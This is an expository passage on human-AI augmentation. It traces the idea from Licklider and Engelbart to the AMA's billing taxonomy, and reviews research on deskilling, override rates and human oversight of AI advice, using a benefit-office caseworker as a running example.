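If a machine had done all that preparation instantly, Licklider could have done the same thinking in 15% of the time. That is the largest possible saving, and it comes from a sample of one, which he admitted was inadequate. He also hoped computers would help people formulate problems by exposing flaws in their reasoning as they worked it out. People would supply the goals and hypotheses and judge the results. The machine would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and draw graphs.

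In 1960 he distinguished this partnership from automation that had fallen short of its goal, where the remaining people "are there more to help than to be helped", an arrangement now called the reverse centaur.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of the functions people considered their own, after a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". His account therefore does not support presenting augmentation as a permanent alternative to automation.

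His scheme also depends on being able to separate preparation from insight. This is often possible, since few people learn much from drawing the axes of a graph. But a caseworker who opens a payslip to copy one figure may notice that the claimant is paid weekly. If the model copies the figure for her, she saves a minute but loses the chance to notice this. Designers probably have to find out job by job which chores a model can take over without the person missing something useful.

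In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a shorter version of his 1962 report, Engelbart (1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as she needs to, and solve it. In the 1962 report, he listed four means by which a culture already does this: artifacts, language, methodology and training. For the caseworker, these would be her software and forms, concepts such as "household", the order in which she checks a file, and the course she took when she joined. Engelbart treated the person and these four means as one system, and thought designers should improve it as a whole, not only the computer.

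His reason was that changing one part affects which other changes are worth making. He imagined a typewriter that would retype any passage a writer swept over with a stylus, roughly what word processors later did. Since rearranging text would be easy, writers could put their thoughts down in any order and sort them out afterwards. The machine would change how people compose as well as how fast they type. So an office that installs a model but keeps its old procedures and training may get only a small part of the benefit.

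Engelbart also tried making a tool worse. He tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing became slow, large and tiring, then asked how a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept records or developed long arguments. The exercise illustrates the point that ordinary literate people are already heavily augmented, though it didn't measure anyone's thinking.

Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term, because he hoped to match existing intelligence better to problems, not to make people more intelligent. He later accepted "intelligence amplification", taking it to mean that the whole system has the greater intelligence and the person's native intelligence is unchanged. He still differed from Ashby on the system's purpose. He thought the key step in solving a complex problem comes from the person's own understanding, and that everything before it serves to bring her understanding to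 that point. The caseworker who signs unread letters would be part of a capable system by Ashby's standard, but Engelbart would have thought the system lacked its main purpose.

### IBM, the American Medical Association and the billing codes

Half a century later, companies and professions began using the idea to describe AI products. In 2017, IBM published principles for its AI, the first of which was that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, adopted its first AI policy in 2018 and called it a policy on augmented intelligence. According to *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* in Becker's Hospital Review, the association had explained its choice of term in a report to its board that May.

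The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* currently defines the term as a conceptualisation of artificial intelligence that "focuses on AI's assistive role" and stresses that "its design enhances human intelligence rather than replaces it". On its face, this excludes any system that decides in a physician's place. The definition doesn't require better results, so a tool designed to enhance a physician's intelligence would satisfy it even if it made her diagnoses worse.

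The AMA uses the term for much more than the definition covers. Both "augmented intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" shorten to "AI", and the AMA's policy on "AI" extends to automated decision-making by health insurers. The policy is right to cover such programs, but the word "augmented" does not help describe them. It is hard to see how a program that refuses to pay for a scan enhances anyone's intelligence, at least from the patient's side.

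The AMA draws the missing distinction in the codes US physicians use to bill for procedures. Since 2021, its *CPT Appendix S* has sorted AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and the editorial panel accepted revisions in May 2026 to make the boundaries clearer. An earlier text, *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, divides the autonomous category into three levels. At level I, the system offers a diagnosis or treatment option that a physician must act on before anything happens. At level II, it initiates such an option but gives an alert and a chance to override it. At level III, it initiates treatment, and a physician who disagrees must act to contest it.

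In Baum and Laux's terms, the physician at level I is in the loop and the physician at level III is on the loop. The medical profession officially uses the term "augmented intelligence", but it also has a billing category for treatment that starts without a physician's approval, because billing codes have to describe whatever hospitals use. A patient therefore can't tell from the term whether a physician will approve her treatment before it starts.

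Sceptics can go further and say the term is meant to reassure physicians. Physicians would like to hear that AI won't replace them, and a company selling software to hospitals would like physicians to welcome it. "Augmented" suits both better than "artificial", whatever the software does. When the AMA announced its first policy, its board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that combining AI with an "irreplaceable human clinician" can outperform either alone. This claim of synergy may be true of some tools, but Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results show that it is not true of the average combination.

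A stated purpose can be tested. If a company advertises its product as improving physicians' decisions, a hospital can measure whether those decisions improve, whereas a buyer can check almost nothing about a claim that the product is "intelligent". But the stated purpose only helps if somebody does the measuring, and asking users isn't enough. According to the AMA, more than three-quarters of physicians in 2026 said that AI improves their ability to care for patients, up from 65% in 2023. That could reflect better tools, but people are often poor judges of how a tool has affected their own performance.

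### Three tests of an augmenting tool

One can judge any tool by whether the person decides better with it (the performance test), whether she is no worse when it is taken away (the removal test), and whether she still sets the goals (the goals test). These tests correspond loosely to early writers' concerns. Licklider expected the partnership to outperform a person alone, Engelbart cared about the person's understanding, and Ashby left only the goals to the person.

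| Tool | Performance: better with it? | Removal: no worse without it afterwards? | Goals: does the person set them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes, at arithmetic | Uncertain, since mental arithmetic may fade | Yes |
| Navigation app | Usually | Probably worse on routes she has only followed | She chooses the destination, but default settings may choose what counts as the best route |
| Benefit model that proposes an outcome | Yes, 900 right against 850, even if she signs unread | Probably worse if she stops reading files | Only if the office decides how to weigh wrong refusals against wrong payments |
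| Benefit model that finds rules and gaps and proposes no outcome | Unknown until the office measures it | More likely to pass, since she still decides every claim | Same condition, and it also matters which gaps the model looks for |

No single test is enough. The caseworker who signs everything unread passes the performance test, a tool that does nothing passes the removal test, and an office that sets its criteria and automates the rest passes the goals test even if no caseworker is involved.

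The office can easily fix the performance test by separately scoring the 100 claims on which the model's proposal is wrong. A caseworker who signs without reading will get none of them right. If the model proposes no outcome, the caseworker has nothing to copy, so any improvement has to come through her own reasoning.

The goals test is awkward to apply in a public office, because Parliament and the caseworker's managers set her goals even when she works without a model. It is more useful there to check whether someone entitled to set the goals has actually set them. Suppose the supplier tuned the model to catch undeclared income because an earlier customer wanted that, and nobody asked the supplier to make it look for allowances that claimants forgot to claim. The caseworker still makes every decision, perhaps more carefully than before, but the tool directs her attention only to reasons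 to refuse.

The removal test is the most disputable. Someone who works out her taxes with a calculator may be hopeless without one, and hardly anyone minds, because calculators are cheap and reliable. Engelbart's view of a person and her tools as one system also suggests that a writer who can't manage with a pencil tied to a brick has not been harmed by using ordinary pencils. By the same reasoning, it is unclear why a caseworker should have to manage without her model.

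The chance that the model will break down is a weak reason to worry about her loss of skill. Suppose she got 850 claims right a week before the model came, and after a year with it she gets 900 right with its help and only 800 without. If the model is out of order one week in fifty, she gets 50 fewer claims right in that week than she would have if the office had never bought it, and 50 more in each of the other 49 weeks. On these numbers, her loss of skill has almost no effect on how many claims she gets right over the year.

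A much better reason is that her job includes checking the model. People rarely need to check a calculator, but the benefit model is wrong on one claim in ten. If she can no longer judge a claim without the model, she can't check it properly in any week, even when it is running normally. The removal test therefore matters most for tools that people are supposed to oversee.

### Skill after exposure to AI: colonoscopy and school mathematics

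Researchers have begun to measure what happens when people go back to working without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

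After the centres introduced AI, they used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the whole drop was a loss of skill, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

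However, the study was observational, and the two periods differed in more than the doctors' exposure to AI. The study covered 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have differed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but couldn't adjust for everything that affects a person's chance of having an adenoma.

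Readers have particular reason for caution because the detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the earlier rate of 28.4% without AI. AI usually raises detection in trials, so the later rate should have been above 28.4% if nothing else had changed. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI didn't make up for it, or something about the later patients or working conditions lowered detection both with and without AI. The second explanation would account for some of the drop that the study attributes to AI exposure. A trial could separate the two by randomly assigning doctors to months with or without AI, then testing all of them without it.

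Bastani and colleagues (2025) did use random assignment in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They assigned whole classes, with nearly a thousand pupils in total, at a Turkish high school to one of three conditions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised problems and then sat an exam without any help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. A third had a tutoring version of the same model, which had the teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes and was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer.

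| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | No significant difference |

Both tools easily passed the performance test, but the plain chatbot failed the removal test. The tutoring version passed it, which is good evidence that the harm comes from the tool's design and not from AI as such. However, it passed only in the sense of doing no harm. Pupils who used it did more than twice as well in practice as pupils who had never used AI, but about the same in the exam, so nearly all of the improvement depended on having the tool.

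The experiment can't show which feature of the tutoring version protected the pupils, because that version both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, while the plain chatbot often got the problems wrong. The exam came directly after practice, so it measured what pupils had just learned, not what they remembered later. Still, random assignment makes this result much stronger than the Polish one. The pupils with the plain chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less, so users' own reports of how much they learned may be unreliable.

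The two studies concern different kinds of loss. The Polish doctors already had the skill and may have lost some of it, while the Turkish pupils were still learning one, and the chatbot hindered them. In a benefit office, experienced caseworkers may stop looking for the things the model checks for, and new ones may never learn to look for them.

Physicians seem to expect the second kind more than the first. In the AMA's 2026 survey, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*, 88% had some concern about skill loss. Seventy per cent worried about today's students and residents, but only 28% worried about themselves. They may be right that trainees are at greater risk, since trainees have less experience. But if the Polish result holds up even in part, experience offers little protection, and the physicians are too confident about their own skills.

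### Thinking with a system and thinking through it

Baum and Laux distinguish between consulting a machine and coming to depend on it for one's view of a case. In what they call complementary intelligence, the person and the machine each form a judgment, and somebody then combines or coordinates the two. In what they call hybrid intelligence, the person forms a judgment through the machine's representations, and that judgment couldn't have had the same content without them.

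Their example of complementary intelligence is breast cancer screening, where an AI marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides on further tests. This is close to a centaur's division of labour. Their example of hybrid intelligence is the surgeon with the augmented-reality display, which combines earlier scans, live sensor data and the AI's classification of tissue.

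They tell the two apart by asking whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by independent means. The radiologist could have, by studying the image without the marks, but the surgeon couldn't. Even a team whose members rely on each other at every step is complementary if each of them makes up her own mind.

The distinction is also independent of whether a decision needs the person, which gives four combinations.

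| | Complementary: she could have judged without the system | Hybrid: she judges through the system |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge who weighs a risk score against her own reading of the case | A surgeon who operates through the display |
| On the loop | An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots and steps in when she sees a problem | A clinician whose idea of a patient in danger has come to follow the early-warning system she oversees |

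Baum and Laux accept that hybridity comes in degrees, and their phrase "in principle" is open to interpretation. The benefit office's caseworker could in principle read the whole file without using the model's summary. But if she has five minutes per claim and always starts from the summary, her judgment depends on the model nearly as much as the surgeon's does on the display. The Polish study suggests that people may also move along this scale without any change in the equipment. A doctor who can find adenomas unaided uses the AI to check her own work, but if her skill declines, she relies increasingly on the AI to find them.

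The more deeply a tool augments someone, the less suited she tends to be to checking it, which is a problem for augmented intelligence. The surgeon's display is a better example of what Engelbart wanted than the judge's risk score, because it changes what she can perceive and think about, while the score only gives the judge one more fact. But the judge can check the score far more easily than the surgeon can check the display. Baum and Laux point out that effective oversight needs some capacity to assess a system independently, and that hybrid intelligence erodes this capacity.

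Deep augmentation doesn't rule out checking. People have long relied on instruments they can't check with the naked eye. They calibrate a microscope, for example, against samples whose contents they know, or compare it with a different instrument. The surgeon can likewise compare the display with a new scan, and the hospital can test it on cases where the pathology laboratory later established where the tumour ended. But other people do most of these checks, before or after the operation, so a hospital can't count the surgeon's presence as the safeguard against a faulty display.

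The benefit office has an easier option than the hospital, because its caseworker can still work without the model. It could have her decide 50 randomly chosen claims a week with the model switched off. If she gets 92% right with help and 85% without, she would make three or four extra mistakes a week, which the office should correct before the letters go out. She would stay in practice, and the office would learn whether her unaided accuracy is falling. A fall from 85% to 80% would be too small to detect in one week's 50 claims, but comparing two ten-week blocks of 500 claims each would probably reveal it.

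The caseworker's average could still hide the loss that matters most, which is in her skill at claims the model gets wrong. She might stay at 85% overall while getting worse at weekly payslips, which the model misreads, like the clinician who stops noticing the patients her early-warning system overlooks. The office should therefore include some claims from past audits that the model got wrong among those she handles unaided, without telling her which they are.

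## What a person adds to a machine's accuracy

A caseworker who checks a model's answers on claims can raise accuracy only by correcting the wrong ones, and she may also change right answers to wrong ones. Her review therefore improves accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils.

### Correct and wrong overrides

Let $a$ be the machine's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. The correct-override rate, $c$, is the share of its wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one. The wrong-override rate, $w$, is the share of its right answers that the person replaces with a wrong one.

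The pair gets a case right if the machine was right and the person left its answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and she corrected it. The first happens in a share $a(1-w)$ of cases and the second in a share $(1-a)c$, so the pair's accuracy is

$$P = a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

Subtracting the machine's own accuracy leaves the difference that the person makes:

$$P - a = (1-a)c - aw$$

The pair beats the machine only if $(1-a)c > aw$, or equivalently, $c/w > a/(1-a)$. The benefit office's model is right 90% of the time, so $a/(1-a)$ is 9, and the caseworker must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

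Suppose she catches half of the model's errors, so $c = 0.5$. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims with the present model and with a much better one.

| Model alone | Wrong-override rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3% | 50 | 27 | 923 |
| 900 | 6% | 50 | 54 | 896 |
| 990 | 3% | 5 | 30 | 965 |

The first row shows synergy. The second shows only augmentation, since the office would get four more claims right without the caseworker. The break-even point is a wrong-override rate of 5.6%. The caseworkers in these two rows would be hard to tell apart by watching them work, since one turns a right answer into a wrong one on about one claim in 37 and the other on about one in 19.

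The formula also covers people who don't review the model's answers. If the caseworker signs without reading, $c$ and $w$ are both zero and the pair scores 900. If she ignores the model and decides every claim herself, the pair scores 850. If she overrides the model on one claim in twenty at random so that she seems to be checking, she corrects 5 wrong answers and spoils 45 right ones, which leaves 860 (assuming each claim is either awarded or refused).

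### What happens when the model gets better

The caseworker in the last row of the table has the same habits as in the first. Those habits added 23 right decisions a week with the old model, but with the new one they result in about 25 fewer. At 99% accuracy, the threshold for $c/w$ rises from 9 to 99, so she breaks even only if she spoils no more than about five right answers a week. As chess engines improved, human partners became less useful in much the same way.

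This comparison simplifies by holding $c$ and $w$ fixed. A caseworker who learns that the model is nearly always right may override it less often, which lowers $w$, but she will probably also miss more of the model's errors. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. An office that updates its model therefore has to measure both rates again.

The office could also give the caseworker only the claims the model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the software flags 200 claims as doubtful, including 60 of the model's 100 errors. The model is right on only 70% of the flagged claims, so the threshold for them is 2.3. The caseworker who reduced the weekly total of correct claims by four when she read everything would now correct 30 errors and introduce about 8, for a total of about 922 correct claims. However, she could not catch the other 40 errors, and the scheme's success depends on how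 well the software flags mistakes.

### When some errors cost more than others

So far every claim has counted the same. Let $B$ be the benefit of correcting an error and $L$ the loss from spoiling a right answer. Leaving aside the caseworker's wages, review pays if

$$(1-a)\,c\,B > a\,w\,L$$

If correcting an error saves ten times as much as spoiling a right answer loses, the caseworker in the second row of the table does much more good than harm. Her 50 corrections save 500 units and her 54 mistakes lose 54, although the number of right decisions falls by four. With the 99% model and the same 6% wrong-override rate, she would save about 50 units and lose 59, so her overrides would do more harm than good even with the tenfold difference.

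A factor of ten is justified only if the caseworker and the model make different kinds of error, because the same error harms the claimant equally whichever of them makes it. A family wrongly refused may lose its home, while a wrong payment costs the office some money. If the model's mistakes are mostly wrong refusals and the caseworker's are mostly wrong payments, the tenfold ratio may be about right. If she is stricter than the model, the ratio could be reversed, and her review would do much more harm than the count of four suggests. The office therefore needs to record whether each override turned a refusal into an award or an award into a refusal.

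Vaccaro and colleagues note that rare errors in radiology and bail decisions can be extremely harmful. A person who reduces those errors may be worth including even if AI is more accurate on average. They suggest measuring performance by the expected harm from different errors, which requires somebody to decide how harmful each error is.

Reviewing 1,000 files also takes her 333 hours, or nearly seven hours for each of her 50 corrections. With the 99% model she would catch only five errors, at about 67 hours each.

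### Two meta-analyses

Few experimenters report $c$ and $w$. Many more compare people with and without AI, and some also measure the AI alone, so a meta-analysis can pool their results. Vaccaro and colleagues have produced two. The 2024 review covered mostly older kinds of AI, so the automated update of 26 October 2026 is the better guide to current systems.

| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
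|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone (augmentation) | g = 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better of the two (synergy) | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes for augmentation, 171 for synergy |

If scores follow a bell curve, a Hedges' g of 0.53, or about half a standard deviation, means that the average person working with AI does better than about 70% of people working alone. How many more claims an office would decide correctly depends on how much its caseworkers vary in accuracy. A g of 0.53 would be a gain of about 2 percentage points if the standard deviation of their accuracy were 4 points, and about 5 if it were 10. The pooled figure also combines speed, accuracy and creative quality, although an office may care about only one.

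#### What went with better and worse results

In the 2024 review, human-AI pairs showed synergy where people alone were better than the AI alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Augmentation was large where the AI was better (g = 0.74), and Vaccaro and colleagues found the same tendency in the update. The override formula accounts for both results, since a more accurate machine gives people more right answers to adopt and fewer wrong ones to correct.

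The machine's accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. The AI was right 73% of the time in both the experiment with fake hotel reviews and the one with pictures of birds, so the threshold for $c/w$ was 2.7 in each. The people classifying birds raised accuracy to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. The people judging hotel reviews lowered it to 69%, so they must have spoiled at least 5% of the AI's right answers, and more if they corrected any errors. The difference therefore lay in how well people chose when to override the AI. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis about skill and trust, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

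The kind of task also mattered. In the 2024 review, pairs lost accuracy on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but did somewhat better than either partner alone when creating something such as a text or picture (g = 0.19). The gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Judging a benefit claim is a decision, so it is the kind of task on which pairs lost accuracy.

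The two analyses produced different results for division of labour and AI explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither made a significant difference, but only three experiments had assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance. In the update, dividing the work was associated with greater augmentation and synergy, and AI explanations were associated with greater augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They tested many factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

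#### How far people checked the automated update

AI agents screened 15,495 records for the update, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and included 420 papers after reading the full text. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages: screening, full-text review and data extraction. They call this a sanity check because it was small and they did it themselves. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

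Finding no errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but nearly one paper in ten could still contain errors. Two models may also make the same mistake.

The sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the 8 of 54 experiments with unusual results, the synergy figure shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. Smaller experiments also tended to report more augmentation, which can happen when researchers publish their successes but not their disappointing results. The 0.53 may therefore be somewhat too high.

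### How many wrong answers people correct

Some experimenters deliberately give people wrong advice, which makes it possible to estimate $c$. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

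When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% of mammograms correctly, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%. When it was correct, all three groups got about 80% right. The benefit office's assumed correct-override rate of 0.5 would have been slightly too high even for the most experienced group.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the benefit office. The researchers gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps to each of 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. A group of 31 worked without suggestions, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had set these suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

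Without suggestions, the caseworkers got 49% right. With suggestions from a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, they got 76% right. That is a large augmentation, but about 20 points less than they would have scored by copying every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau", because the caseworkers' accuracy levelled off while the chatbot's kept rising.

On the 35 questions where the researchers could compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions, caseworkers were right 38% of the time alone, 73% with a right suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. In the formula, $c$ is then 0.185 and $w$ is 0.27, so the pair beats the caseworker alone if the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time, but beats the chatbot only if it is right less than about 41% of the time. Any chatbot worth installing would be more accurate than that, so these caseworkers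 would show augmentation without synergy.

The same caseworkers accepted wrong suggestions and rejected right ones, so they showed both overreliance and underreliance. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. The caseworkers' opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with a good chatbot about as often as with a bad one. This is a reason to doubt that improving a model would by itself make wrong overrides rare.

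A real office should do better than these figures, because the caseworkers in the experiment had no file to consult, the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, and they typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. Only about half the questions resembled their daily work. Even so, an assumed wrong-override rate of 3% is far below the 27% in the experiment, so a manager shouldn't take it for granted.

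### When the machine breaks down

A human check seems most valuable when a reliable machine starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them it had been 96% accurate in validation.

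The sounds came in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the advice so that 90% of it was correct in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also showed a picture of a different recording from the one that was playing, as another clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was 90% accurate in the first block, so participants must have wrongly overridden at least 9.5% of its right answers, however often they corrected its one mistake. In the last block all the advice was wrong, so 58% is also their correct-override rate. That is higher than in the mammogram study, but there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

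Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, and could then keep or change their answer. This is a cognitive forcing technique, a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but they found no overall difference between the groups. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right and those who saw the advice first got 65%. That gap is only about 1.75 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

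The participants who judged first gave up right answers after seeing wrong advice. They had not become worse at hearing murmurs, since the accuracy of their first answers didn't decline significantly over the four blocks. But their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI.

This was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. If a physician is right 75% of the time, believes the system is right 96% of the time, and makes errors unrelated to the system's, she should expect the system to be right in eight disagreements out of nine. But the number of disagreements should have made her suspicious. She would expect to differ from such a system on about 27% of sounds, but in the last block she would differ on 75%. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline without a prompt, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

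Even an imperfect reviewer can be worth having in case the model breaks down. Suppose the benefit office's model gets 900 claims right in a normal week but only 500 in one week out of fifty, when something goes wrong. A caseworker with $c = 0.5$ and $w = 0.06$ lowers the number of right decisions by four in each normal week and raises it from 500 to 720 in the bad week. Over the fifty weeks the office gains 24 right decisions, although her review slightly lowers the total in 49 of them.

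That is a small benefit for a year of reading every file, and systemic oversight may protect against errors with less work. Four hundred extra errors in a week would probably change the share of claims refused, so an analyst who tracks that share could stop the model without reviewing each claim. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers monitor performance across many patients.

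### Does it help to judge first?

The heart-sound result conflicts with several earlier ones. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than showing people explanations of the AI's advice. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with a similar one lower in carbohydrate, as Agudo, Liberal and colleagues describe in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). When the AI was wrong, those who had answered first did better than those who had seen its answer first, though both groups still showed some automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* also reports that cognitive forcing helped most with people who enjoy effortful thinking, and that there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they liked and trusted it.

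Agudo and colleagues' own experiment helps reconcile these results, because it measured people's judgments with and without the AI's assessment on the screen. In the experiment, 150 laypeople in Spain read witness testimony and rated the probability that defendants were guilty as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave an assessment, which contradicted the testimony in the last of three cases.

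In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, only 43% ended with the right answer. That was not significantly different from the 34% among people who saw the assessment first. Most of the advantage of judging first disappeared once people saw the AI's assessment, and the same thing seems to have happened to the physicians.

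In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong assessment, while 67 chose "medium". A caseworker deciding whether to refuse a claim has no such middle option, but she might send it back for more documents, which would make the claimant wait.

People who judge first also do worse when the machine is right. In the two cases where the machine's assessment was correct, 63% of those who had already seen it judged both cases correctly, against 35% of those who had not. If the office recorded only first judgments and ignored the model, it would avoid the harm but also lose this help.

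Judging first improved final answers in the food task but not in the other two. No experiment compared the tasks directly, so any explanation is tentative. People can usually give a reason why rice contains more carbohydrate than spinach, and a reason is easier to hold on to than an impression of a faint murmur. The physicians had also heard that the AI was 96% accurate, which gave them grounds to defer to it.

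The form of the answer may matter too. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated, from 0 to 100, the probability that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and then revised it were the most accurate. On such a scale, people can move part of the way towards the machine's estimate, and averaging two imperfect estimates often reduces the error. They can't do this when they have to choose between "normal" and "abnormal".

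Another possibility is that success depends on how easily people can check the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also reports that three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, which are presumably hard to check. In the benefit office, showing the payslip beside the income the model read from it would let the caseworker spot a misreading in seconds. That would probably help her more than a rule that she must decide first.

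A different design did raise clinicians' scores. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 US physicians work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The physician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Physicians who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who consulted it after giving their own answer scored 82%. The score with ordinary medical references was 75%.

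Unlike in the heart-sound experiment, the AI's advice was usually good (it scored 87% or 90% alone; the paper gives both figures), and the physicians could read its reasons for disagreeing. Everett and colleagues planted no wrong advice, so their trial can't show whether a list of disagreements helps people reject an AI's errors. The list did help physicians correct their own errors. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI. The AI was in effect reviewing the physicians, so its review can be judged as a person's would be, by counting the answers it corrected and the answers it spoiled.

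The pairs in this trial did no better than the AI alone, so this is another case of augmentation without synergy. Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI's "independent" analysis leaned towards the physician's answer when it had been given that answer first. An office that wants two separate opinions should withhold the caseworker's view from the model until the model has produced its own.

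### What laboratory tasks leave out

These experiments probably understate what people can contribute in some jobs. The physicians in the heart-sound study had no access to vital signs, a medical history or the patient, any of which might have exposed wrong advice. In practice, reviewers often have the best chance of correcting a machine when they have information it lacks.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a child-welfare hotline where an algorithm had shown call workers some miscalculated risk scores. When the display wrongly marked cases as mandatory referrals for investigation, the workers referred 57% of them and overrode the rest. They were more likely to override a seriously miscalculated score than a correct one, using other information about the case. This is evidence from real work that people can tell good advice from bad without anyone pointing out the errors.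 The share they overrode is not strictly a correct-override rate, though, because a child can need help even when the score is wrong.

Laboratory tasks may also overstate how well people catch a machine's errors. Experimenters often make the machine wrong in a third or half of cases, while a caseworker with a queue of files may see dozens of correct proposals between errors. Schlicker and colleagues point out that staying alert is especially hard when a system has been working flawlessly. Short experiments also don't measure how people's skills change over years or how a mistake affects the claimant.

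An office therefore has to measure its own pair, and its impressions are a poor substitute. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their systems work. Fortunately, the office can find out whether review raises accuracy without auditing every claim. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which concerns methods for overriding a vote and not human reviewers, uses an equation that applies here too. If $N$ is the number of cases, $R$ the number of wrong answers put right and $D$ the number of right answers spoiled, the change in accuracy is

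$$\Delta A = \frac{R - D}{N}$$

Every case that counts towards $R$ or $D$ is an override, so the office only has to audit the overrides. For the caseworker who corrects 50 claims and spoils 54, auditing 104 files instead of 1,000 is enough to show that her overrides result in four fewer right decisions a week. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* also covers overrides that replace one wrong answer with another, such as a new but still incorrect amount of benefit. These take up the caseworker's time without changing the number of right decisions.

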